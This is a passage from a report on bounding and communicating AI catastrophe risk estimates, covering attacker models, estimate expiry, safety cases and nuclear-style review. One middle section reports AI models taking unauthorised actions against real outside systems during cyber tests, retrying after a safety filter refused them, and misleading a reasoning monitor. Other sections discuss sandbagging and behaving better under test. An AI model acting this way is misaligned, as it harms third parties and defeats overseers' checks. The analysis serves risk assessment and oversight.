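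In the two-route example, suppose the group knows that the second route succeeds with probability 0.06 but does not know how well the new defences protect the first route. The analyst thinks the group's estimate for the first route could be anything from 0.02 to 0.10, with all values equally likely. The group will choose the first route if its estimate is above 0.06, which happens half the time. The average chance of success is then (0.04 + 0.06)/2 = 0.05, and the yearly risk is 0.005.

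That figure depends on the analyst's distribution for the group's estimate. Without that distribution, the risk could be anywhere between 0.004 and 0.006. 0.006 is the safer figure to compare with the tolerance limit, for the same reason that an envelope is safer than a weighted average of models.

An attacker model replaces one assumption with several. The analyst has to specify:

- what the attacker wants, and how much they care about cost or getting caught
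- which options they have, and what resources
- what they know about the defences
- how they make decisions

An attacker may choose at random, repeat old habits, or try to work out what the defender expects. Banks and colleagues call doubt about how the attacker chooses "concept uncertainty". The analyst can mix several possibilities, for example by giving each of three ways of reasoning a probability of one third. Banks and colleagues acknowledge that all such methods take considerable effort, and the probability of each attacker action is still the hardest quantity to obtain.

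These assumptions are especially hard to support for AI catastrophes. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) notes that catalogues of past attacker behaviour are less suited to decisions made before an AI model's release, when analysts must reason about people who have not yet acted. The survey *Agentic AI Security* (2025) found that most work on AI agents tests defences only against attackers who do not adapt to them. In AI research more generally, attackers have commonly defeated defences soon after their release. An upper limit of 0.40 on the chance that defences fail is probably too low if it comes only from tests against attackers who do not adapt.

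An analyst can instead drop the distributions and assume the attacker responds in the most damaging way. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) takes this approach to attacks on financial systems. The defender commits to a design, and the attacker then chooses quantities that an ordinary model would fix, such as where a failure starts to spread. The risk is the harm from the most damaging response the model allows. The analyst doesn't have to guess how likely each kind of attacker is, but the result covers only the responses the analyst allowed.

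### How long an estimate lasts

Even if no attacker changes plans, an estimate can expire as AI improves. Suppose that one factor in the running example, the chance that AI supplies the missing skill, doubles every 12 months. After t months, the upper limit on the yearly risk is 0.008 × 2^(t/12). It reaches the tolerance limit of 0.01 when

t = 12 × log₂(0.01/0.008) ≈ 3.9 months

By then the upper limit on the skill step has risen only from 0.20 to 0.25. The table shows how the expiry date changes under other invented assumptions.

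| Assumption | Months until the upper limit reaches 0.01 |
|---|---|
| Skill step doubles every 6 months | 1.9 |
| Skill step doubles every 12 months | 3.9 |
| Skill step doubles every 24 months | 7.7 |
| Skill step and chance that defences fail both double every 12 months | 1.9 |
| Skill step doubles every 12 months; chance that defences fail halves every 24 months | 7.7 |
| Skill step doubles every 12 months, but the upper limit starts at 0.004 | 15.9 |

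Halving the initial risk extends the estimate by exactly one doubling time, here 12 months, so a safeguard that looks like a large improvement may add only a year.

The 3.9 months may also be too long, because it is the time until the *rate* of risk passes 0.01 a year. If the tolerance limit applies to the next 12 months as a whole, the analyst has to add up a risk that rises throughout that period. The total is 0.008/ln 2, or about 0.0115, so the estimate is already over the limit on the day the analyst makes it.

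Steady doubling is only an illustration. A probability cannot exceed 1, so the probability of the skill step would have to stop rising after about 28 months, when the upper limit on the yearly risk would be 0.04. Real capabilities may also jump when a developer releases a new model. The calculation is most useful for finding how small a change would invalidate an estimate, and here a 25% increase in any one factor is enough.

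### Keeping an estimate current

Jackson and colleagues, whose 2026 workshop discussed the problem, describe most current AI risk models as snapshots. These models typically represent one likely attack against an assumed set of defences. But attackers and defenders may respond to each other within a single attack lasting hours or weeks, and their methods also change from month to month. Jackson and colleagues doubt that modelling one representative attack is enough to cover a year, let alone several.

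Analysts could index the model to measured capability by making some inputs depend on a benchmark score. In a hypothetical version, the upper limit on the skill step is 0.20 when the best AI system scores 50 out of 100, and it rises linearly to 0.30 at a score of 100. The yearly limit then reaches 0.01 at a score of 75, whenever that happens. In SaferAI's similar cyber models, experts estimated each factor for a given level of benchmark performance.

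Indexing is quick and doesn't require a forecast of progress. However, it assumes that the relationship between scores and real attacks stays the same, even though attackers learn to use the systems better and defenders respond. It also stops working when systems reach the top of the benchmark. In the invented version, every system that scores 100 gets a limit of 0.30, no matter how much more capable it is than the first one that did.

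Rebuilding the model when set triggers occur can account for changes in structure as well as inputs. Workshop participants did not agree on how often to update, but generally thought that new evidence should prompt an update, not the calendar alone. Jackson and colleagues suggest triggers such as the release of a much more capable model, a new kind of attack, a new test result, or the failure of a core assumption. As an example of the last trigger, the National Research Council's committee said that a first bioterrorist attack would change every assumption and parameter in the DHS assessment.

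In the running example, a yearly review would leave the estimate out of date for about eight months of every twelve. A trigger does better only if it allows for rebuilding time. If a rebuild takes two months, the analyst has to start when the upper limit on the skill step reaches about 0.22, because waiting until 0.25 would leave the risk over the limit for two months. Somebody also has to watch for the triggers, and workshop participants worried that both risk modelling and AI testing have too few resources to keep up.

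The most ambitious option is to model change over time, with separate values for each period and rules for how attackers and defenders respond to each other. Jackson and colleagues consider this technically feasible but warn that it adds many parameters and much uncertainty. A standard Bayesian network, which represents how some events affect the probability of others, cannot directly contain a loop in which attack and defence affect each other. Simulations of many interacting agents can, but the modeller has to justify the rules each agent follows.

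Triggers look like the best starting point for catastrophe risk, with indexing for steps that researchers can test often. Full dynamics seem more worthwhile for common cybercrime, where analysts have enough incidents to estimate how quickly attackers and defenders respond. For mass harm, analysts would mostly be adding guesses about response speed to existing guesses about probability.

### The 2026 testing incidents

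Events in 2026 showed how an AI system's behaviour can combine with an ordinary mistake to create a pathway to harm. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic examined four cases in which one of its Claude models gained unauthorised access to real outside systems during a cybersecurity test. The models were told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the test environment connected. As is standard in such tests, the models were running without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic puts on released versions.

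Anthropic had reported three of these incidents on 30 July, after reviewing 141,006 test runs, and at first described them as closer to operational failures. The models seemed to have attacked real targets because they mistook them for part of a simulation. By September the company instead thought that the models had tended to dismiss evidence that the systems were real, and had recklessly pursued their tasks. When researchers replayed one case with clearer evidence that the environment was real, the model, Claude Mythos 5, still took harmful actions and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

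The two accounts call for different risk models. Under the first, the misconfiguration and the misleading instructions explain nearly all of what happened, so better test environments would remove most of the risk. Under the second, the model's behaviour is a separate cause that could lead to harm in other settings. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes an incident that supports the second account. During testing, the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access, and the model took unauthorised actions on the live internet. A risk pathway that required a misconfiguration would have excluded this incident.

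None of the published risk models described earlier includes this pathway. SaferAI's nine cyber scenarios all begin with human attackers. Carlsmith's chain requires AI systems that seek power, whereas Anthropic found no sign of goals beyond the assigned task. Wisakanto and colleagues' framework is a method for generating scenarios, so a team using it might have identified this pathway. Jackson and colleagues say that established cyber risk frameworks do not account for AI systems as autonomous attackers.

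The separate causes were not new, since Anthropic had reported milder forms of both behaviours in earlier models and misconfigured computers are common. But the company's pre-release tests had never included an exercise that contained signs of both simulation and reality and could not be solved by permitted means. Analysts could look for similar gaps by pairing each known tendency of an AI system with each ordinary operational failure that might let the system act on it. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) finds that most organisations do not systematically list even the ways people could misuse their systems.

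It is also difficult to estimate the probability of this pathway. The three incidents in the July report involved six runs, or about one in 23,500 of those reviewed. That rate mostly reflects how rarely a model had the opportunity. In a simulated version of the situation, Claude Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs, and two newer models did so in 31% and 33%. Anthropic warns that these rates are probably too high, because the automated tester tried to provoke bad behaviour. Still, an analyst who used one in 23,500 would underestimate the risk if opportunities became more common. The July search also missed some runs with internet access, including the one that contained the fourth incident.

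AI systems can also adapt to defences. Anthropic tested an automatic filter that checks each action before the system carries it out. The filter would have refused 66% of Claude Mythos 5's actions. In a limited number of replays, the model often responded to a refusal by trying something similar. If its attempts were independent, three tries would give it a 71% chance of getting at least one past the filter. The real chance is probably lower, because Anthropic saw only fairly simple variations and expects that the filter would mostly have stopped the model. Still, the refusal rate for single actions is not enough to determine how often a filter would stop a system, because that also depends on what the system does after a refusal.

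### When an AI system behaves differently under test

Indexing, triggers and validation all depend on test results, so sandbagging (deliberate underperformance) would undermine all three. An AI system that recognised tests might also behave unusually well during safeguard tests. Researchers would then underestimate both the skill step and the chance that defences fail.

Small errors compound when they point the same way. In the running example, suppose the true upper limits on the skill step and on the chance that defences fail are each 12% higher than the tests suggest. The yearly limit then rises from 0.008 to 0.10 × 0.224 × 0.448, or just over 0.01. Running more tests of the same kind would make the analyst more confident in the wrong figures. A capability index would stay too low, and a trigger based on test scores might never go off.

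Simulated tests can also overstate risk. In Anthropic's simulated versions of the incidents, the newer models took severely harmful actions only when they had stated, correctly, that the environment was a simulation, so they might behave better when they think a situation is real. This is only partly reassuring, because in the original incidents a model treated the real internet as a simulation.

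A single behaviour affected two layers of protection in one of these cases. Anthropic tested a monitor that reads an AI system's written reasoning along with its actions. The monitor flagged only about 1% of Claude Mythos 5's actions, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated. With the reasoning removed, the monitor flagged about 50%. An analyst who treated the model's behaviour and the monitor's failure as independent would have multiplied their probabilities, even though the two partly shared a cause.

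Bias can also enter through the expert estimates if analysts use language models to supply them. Jackson and colleagues call this a circularity problem, since the tools that estimate the risk are built in the same way as the systems being assessed. More capable systems might become better at recognising evaluations, and might then give estimates that serve aims other than accuracy. The workshop did not reject the use of language models for this purpose, but these concerns are a strong reason not to let one language model supply every input.

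Analysts can calculate the limits with and without an allowance for misleading tests, and keep the range that covers both results. They still need evidence from outside the tests to set the size of that allowance. The best sources are probably incident reports and the usage logs that Jackson and colleagues recommend monitoring, because they record what systems did when they were not being evaluated.

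## Reporting the estimate and judging whether it reassures falsely

An estimate such as "at most 0.008 a year" is short enough for a briefing note, but the assumptions behind it usually stay in an appendix, where readers can easily miss them. An analyst can make this less likely by never reporting the base range alone.

### Keeping the conditions next to the numbers

The table collects the earlier results for the running example. Each result assumes that the input ranges are right, apart from the change named in its row.

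| Calculation (invented example) | Yearly risk | What else has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Base range | 0.0001 to 0.008 | The three events are independent and all necessary |
| Unknown dependence | 0 to 0.10 | A catastrophe still requires a group to try |
| Rival structure, in an envelope with the base range | 0.0001 to 0.04 | One of the two structures is right, and the events are independent |
| Measured error added to the skill step | 0 to 0.026 | The error is no larger for real attackers than the volunteer trial allows for |
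| Missing pathways at four times the known risk | 0.0001 to 0.04 | The record of rockets and reactors is a fair guide to AI |
| Missing pathways, with no evidence about them | 0.0001 to 1 | Nothing further |
| Expiry date | Base upper limit reaches 0.01 after 3.9 months | The skill step doubles every 12 months |

The first four rows cover only the malicious-group pathway, and the two rows on missing pathways cover the total risk. Only the base range stays below the tolerance limit of 0.01, so an analyst who reports that row alone leaves out every range that reaches the limit.

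Adding up the increases can give a worst case that is too high or too low. Unknown dependence raises the upper limit of 0.008 by 0.092 and the rival structure raises it by 0.032, so adding both gives 0.132. That is too high, because this pathway needs a group to try, which happens with probability at most 0.10. Adding the increases for the rival structure and missing pathways to 0.008 gives 0.072, which is too low because the total is 0.20 if the known risk is 0.04 and the missing risk is four times that.

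The analyst should instead choose a combination of assumptions and recalculate. This is fairly simple here because the limit of 0.10 already covers the other three rows for the listed pathway. The total risk is then at most 0.10 plus the probability of catastrophe through missing pathways. A one-sentence summary could read: "The yearly risk from this pathway is at most 0.008 if the three events are independent and at most 0.10 even if they are not, and the model sets no limit on the risk from other pathways."

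Risk estimates for separate pathways can be added together. Nuclear analysts add the risks from fires, earthquakes and internal faults, but Drouin and colleagues warn that some of these estimates may be much more cautious than others. They ask plant operators to report each contribution as well as the total. The same rule would suit AI risk estimates, since the one for phishing might be based on incident data and the one for an escaped AI system on guesswork.

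AI developers have little official guidance on reporting risk estimates. The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) refers to risk modelling as a way to analyse how a risk could lead to concrete harm. According to Ziosi and colleagues, the Code also requires monitoring after release and, under specified conditions, independent outside assessors. It gives high-level examples of risk estimates, but Ziosi and colleagues find no specific guidance on how to keep an estimate useful while showing its uncertainty and the variety of possible pathways. General risk standards do at least allow an analyst to express a risk with more than one value.

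Even a well-labelled range can mislead. Half of the risk analysts in the poll by Ferson and Siegrist treated every value in a range as equally likely. A policymaker who does the same with "0 to 0.10" will conclude that the risk is about 0.05, five times the tolerance limit, but the calculation does not support that figure. The report should state that there is no known reason to think the middle of the range is more likely than the ends.

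### The charge of false assurance

A bounded estimate could do more harm than a best guess, mainly because an upper limit sounds like a guarantee, whereas most people know that a guess can be wrong. If the limit comes from one narrow model, decision-makers may relax more than they would have after reading "about 0.0019, but we are unsure".

Defenders of bounds can answer that this is a fault in the reporting. The full table shows that the input ranges behind the figure of 0.0019 also allow a risk of 0.10, but the figure alone does not. Wide limits also show which knowledge is missing. Here, evidence about dependence would narrow the range far more than a better estimate of any one input. This answer seems right but incomplete. A developer that wants to release a product has a reason to stop looking for alternative structures once one gives a passing result, so somebody else should help choose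 the rows of the table.

A more basic objection is that nobody has grounds for such numbers at all. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make this case in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They consider three ways to justify a probability to a sceptic:

- From past cases. Insurers can do this for car accidents, but no past event resembles human extinction caused by AI closely enough.
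- From a theory. Astronomers can extrapolate from thousands of small asteroid impacts to large ones because the system is purely physical. AI risk depends on technical progress and governance, for which no such theory exists.
- From a forecaster's judgement, backed by a good track record. Track records on ordinary events show very little about skill at judging rare ones.

They support the last point with a thought experiment. Two forecasters always know the true probability of an event, but one of them never reports a probability below 1% and so exaggerates every smaller risk. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that it would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure of detecting the difference under one common scoring rule, and a trillion under another. Those figures assume that the two forecasters answer different questions. If they answered the same ones, a rough calculation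 gives about 100,000 forecasts under either rule, which is still far more than anyone could collect.

Narayanan and Kapoor object only to using forecasts in public policy, and accept that they may help companies and other private decision-makers. A government that restricts open releases of AI models, for example, burdens people who may reasonably reject the forecast behind the restriction, so it owes them an explanation they can check.

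Bounds avoid part of this criticism, since an analyst who reports a range does not have to claim to know where in it the truth lies. But the ends of the input ranges also need justification. The limit of 0.10 on the yearly probability that a capable group tries is a judgment, and it is open to the same three questions. Narayanan and Kapoor also point out that no model can estimate the probability that it is wrong. Both sides agree that if the analyst keeps only what the evidence strictly supports, the upper limit on the total risk is 1, which gives a policymaker no usable number.

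An upper limit above the tolerance limit means that nobody has shown the risk to be acceptable, not that anyone has shown it to be high. An analyst who knew nothing about aliens could put an upper limit of 1 on the probability that they land next year. People disagree about what follows from such a limit because they disagree about who has to prove what, which is a political question that no calculation can settle. The limit is worthless to someone who thinks a government must justify its restrictions, but decisive to someone who thinks a developer must justify exposing the public to a new technology.

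AI risk modellers offer a different defence, that a model can rank safety measures correctly even if its total is wrong. The running example partly supports this. Suppose one measure cuts the chance that defences fail from 0.40 to 0.20, and another cuts the chance that a group tries from 0.10 to 0.06.

| Structure (invented example) | Upper limit with better defences | Upper limit with fewer attempts |
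|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.004 | 0.0048 |
| AI always supplies the skill | 0.02 | 0.024 |
| Unknown dependence | 0.10 | 0.06 |

The first two structures give totals that differ fivefold, but better defences rank higher under both. If independence is not assumed, better defences do not lower the upper limit at all, and the ranking reverses. Comparisons between measures are therefore safer to rely on than totals, but they also need a table of alternative structures.

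### Asking about the evidence for and against

Lohn proposes replacing the single probability with two quantities, belief and plausibility. Belief is the strength of the evidence that something will happen. Plausibility is one minus the strength of the evidence that it will not. For a star on the partly seen die, belief is the lower limit of 1/6, plausibility is the upper limit of 4/6, and the gap between them measures ignorance.

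Two experts who both give extinction a probability of 0.25 can differ widely in belief and plausibility. For an expert with no ignorance, both figures are 0.25. For one whose evidence is worth only 0.001 for extinction and 0.003 against it, belief is 0.001 and plausibility is 0.997. Lohn recommends that policymakers keep asking for probabilities but also ask how strong the evidence is that the event will happen and how strong the evidence is that it will not.

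The second question is especially useful for judging a bounded estimate. To call 0.008 the plausibility of an AI catastrophe this year, the analyst in the running example would have to claim evidence worth 0.992 against a catastrophe by *any* route. The model provides that much against only one pathway, and only if the events are independent. Without independence, it provides 0.90 against that pathway, and in either case it provides no evidence against catastrophes that need no malicious group.

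Combining several experts' answers is harder. Lohn takes two experts who are 15% and 20% certain of a catastrophe. If the remaining 85% and 80% represent ignorance, their combined belief is 0.32 and the plausibility is 1. If the remainders instead represent certainty that there will be no catastrophe, Dempster's rule, a standard formula, gives 0.042 for both belief and plausibility. Yager's rule, which treats disagreement between the experts as ignorance, gives a belief of 0.03 and a plausibility of 0.32. The plausibility can therefore range from 0.042 to 1 for the same two percentages, depending on what the experts meant and which formula the analyst chooses.

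Both rules also assume that the experts are independent. Suppose two analysts each assign 0.90 to "no catastrophe" and the remaining 0.10 to ignorance. Combining their assessments reduces the ignorance to 0.10 × 0.10, so the plausibility of a catastrophe falls from 0.10 to 0.01. If both analysts used the same model, the plausibility has fallen to the tolerance limit because the rule counted one analysis twice. Lohn suggests a different formula, similar to averaging, for experts who have looked at the same evidence.

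Lohn acknowledges that no formula for combining opinions suits every case, that some give paradoxical results, and that combining conflicting opinions can produce figures that are no longer limits on a probability. Belief and plausibility are still attempts to "quantify the unknowable", and experts have had less practice estimating them than estimating probabilities. Lohn mainly aims to communicate risk better and claims no proven gain in accuracy. The two questions seem well worth adopting for that purpose, but the combination rules add another choice of structure to an estimate that already has too many.

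### Recording doubts in a safety case

A developer that wants to release an AI system may write a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for a stated use. Assurance 2.0 is a method for building such arguments and testing how much confidence they deserve. It requires people to search for "defeaters", specific reasons a claim might be false, and to record how they dealt with each one.

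Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, applied the method to an argument that an AI system cannot seriously help with cyberattacks. They separate a claim about risk from confidence in the argument for it. A forecaster may predict sun while knowing that such predictions fail one time in 20. Similarly, an analyst may claim that the risk is at most 0.008 and be 95% confident in the argument for that limit.

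High confidence in a whole argument requires much higher confidence in each of its parts. For a fragment with seven parts, Barrett and colleagues found that 95% confidence overall required 99.3% confidence in each. Multiplying the seven confidences gives this result (0.993⁷ ≈ 0.95), as does adding the seven doubts (7 × 0.7% = 4.9%). Adding the doubts gives the Fréchet lower limit on overall confidence, which holds whatever the dependence between the parts.

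Even 95% confidence may be far too low for a catastrophe. If nothing limits the risk when the argument is wrong, the running example stays within 0.01 only if the chance of error is about 0.2% or less. An argument with seven parts would then need about 99.97% confidence in each. Barrett and colleagues think it would be very hard to reach even 99.3% for claims about uncertain future events. They note that several different arguments for the same claim might help, but only if they are actually independent.

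The list of defeaters is probably more valuable than the percentages. In the running example, one defeater would be "the same AI system may supply the skill and weaken the defences", listed with the evidence on each side and the test that could settle it. Barrett and colleagues want people outside the company to make finding defeaters their explicit goal. They would rank each one by how much it could damage the argument, how likely it is to hold up, and how much work it would take to resolve. Dependence would rank near the top here because it raises the upper limit more than twelvefold.

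The person who makes the decision also has to understand the doubts. For executives with little technical background, the same paper recommends showing confidence visually where possible. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, go further and ask the decision-maker to sign a personal statement explaining why they understand enough to make the decision, what they do not understand, and whether that matters. The safety case must also show that every simplification is "true enough" for the decision. In the running example, the independence assumption would fail that test because dropping it changes the decision. It would pass if the tolerance limit were 0.2, at least for the listed pathway.

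That proposal is at an early stage. The team tried it on a fictional robotics company and on a published argument that advanced AI would kill everyone. They also devised tests of a decision-maker's understanding, but nobody has taken them yet.

### An outside review of a developer's risk report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) assesses catastrophic risk without reaching a numerical bound. Its section on misalignment, meaning AI systems that act against their developers' intentions, argues for claims with verbal probabilities, such as that unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely. It also argues that the company's threat modelling is sufficient, which is a claim about completeness. The limitations it lists include that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes and that capabilities may change suddenly with scale.

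METR, which evaluates AI systems and their risks, reviewed this section in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed as a best guess that the risk of catastrophic harm was low as of July 2026. But they based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and much less on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect the risk if it were higher. After seeing examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, they also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

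Someone who hears only that an outside reviewer agreed would miss both conditions. If the risk is low because the models cannot do enough damage, the conclusion stops holding as they improve, even if their alignment gets no worse. The doubt about detection also limits how much evidence the report's own conclusion can provide. Suppose, with invented figures, that a company's methods lead it to report "low risk" 95% of the time when the risk is low and 80% of the time when it is high. A reader who started at even odds should be only 54% sure that the risk is low after reading the report.

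Jurkovic and colleagues describe the review as relatively lightweight and based solely on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, although it made no redactions and METR kept its conclusions. METR had much more access for *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), its November review of another section. It again agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. One person could fairly summarise that finding as "risk low" and another as "warning threshold possibly passed", so a report needs to give both.

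Reviews can also lead to changes in the report. In May, METR (2026) published two versions of its review of the equivalent section in Anthropic's February report. The second version covered changes that METR expected Anthropic to make.

### Deciding when the upper limit is too wide

Nuclear regulators have a procedure for estimates that come close to a limit or exceed it. When a plant operator uses a risk model to support a request for a change at a plant, staff at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission compare the result with the acceptance guideline, their equivalent of a tolerance limit. Drouin and colleagues divide the results into four regimes. The last column shows which figure from the running example would fall into each.

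| Regime | Estimate compared with the limit | What the staff do | Running example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | About ten times lower, or more | Check the plans for monitoring; generally no audit | 0.0001 (base lower limit) |
| 2 | Less than ten times lower, but not near | Look harder at peer-review findings; audit unlikely | 0.0019 (average) |
| 3 | Slightly below or above | Expect extra protective measures; probably audit the model | 0.008 (base upper limit) |
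| 4 | Clearly above | Usually refuse, unless the change lowers the plant's overall risk | 0.10 (unknown dependence) |

The running example could fall in any of the four regimes, so the choice of figure largely determines how closely anyone examines it. Nuclear staff mainly use the mean, so they treat a request with a mean in regime 2 and a 95th percentile in regime 3 as regime 2. That is defensible where failure records support the distributions and staff review the model's structure separately. It would be a poor rule for AI because it would put the running example in regime 2 based on an average that assumes every input value is equally likely.

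Other parts of the procedure would carry over well. An operator whose estimate is well below the limit has to find the modelling assumptions that could raise it to the limit. If the estimate is near or over the limit, every relevant assumption counts as key. The staff also check whether the model covers everything the decision depends on, and they will probably reject the risk argument if it omits something relevant without a good justification. The running example would fail this check as an argument about total risk, however low its estimate.

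An operator whose model does not cover fires can narrow the request by excluding any equipment that protects against fire. Similarly, an AI developer could release a system but withhold its ability to run code on outside computers until the developer has modeled what the system might do there. Staged deployment, which starts with a few vetted users, also narrows the decision.

However, a first stage without incidents is only weak evidence that the risk of catastrophe is low. Even if the yearly risk were 10%, the chance of getting through a month without a catastrophe would be about 99%. An early stage is more useful for finding common failures, such as filters that users can easily get around, before many people have access.

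A safety margin requires the estimate to be well below the limit. Suppose a regulator in the running example demanded a base upper limit of 0.001, a tenth of the 0.01 tolerance limit. The developer could meet this by strengthening defences until their chance of failure was 0.05. If AI then always supplied the skill, the risk would be at most 0.005, still below the tolerance limit. If missing pathways instead carried nine times the known risk, the total would be 0.01. Both errors together would bring it to 0.05. The worst case of dependence would also bring it to 0.05, even for the listed pathway alone. A tenfold margin therefore covers some single errors in the model but not several at once.

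Another layer of defence can do more, provided that it works when the others have failed. With unknown dependence, the limit on the listed pathway is 0.10. Adding a layer that fails at most one time in ten after all the others have failed would lower it to 0.01. A layer that fails one time in ten on average may achieve nothing, because its failures may come in those same cases. Drouin and colleagues give the example of a plant that posts a person to watch for fires while a fire barrier is out of action, which helps against fires that grow slowly but is useless against a sudden electrical explosion. They also warn operators not to use such measures as a substitute for developing the right model. Human review of suspicious AI use has the same weakness as the fire watch, since it may stop a plot that takes weeks but not an AI agent that finishes in minutes.

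Monitoring can replace a prediction that nobody knows how to make. Nuclear operators who relax the special requirements on some equipment have no accepted model of how much less reliable it will become. They assume a limit on the deterioration, show that deterioration up to that limit would have little effect on risk, and then monitor the equipment to check that the limit holds. In the running example, the skill step can rise from 0.20 to 0.25 before the base limit reaches 0.01, so a developer could promise to keep testing the skill step and to withdraw the system if it exceeds 0.25.

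Under the guidance, the criterion must also be realistic for the amount of data available. If the true success rate is 0.20, a developer would need about 170 volunteers to have an even chance of showing, with 95% confidence, that it is below 0.25. Such a test would be expensive but possible, and the developer would have to repeat it for each major release. No similar test could show that the chance of a capable group trying has stayed below 0.10, so the developer would have to withdraw or restrict the system on much weaker evidence.
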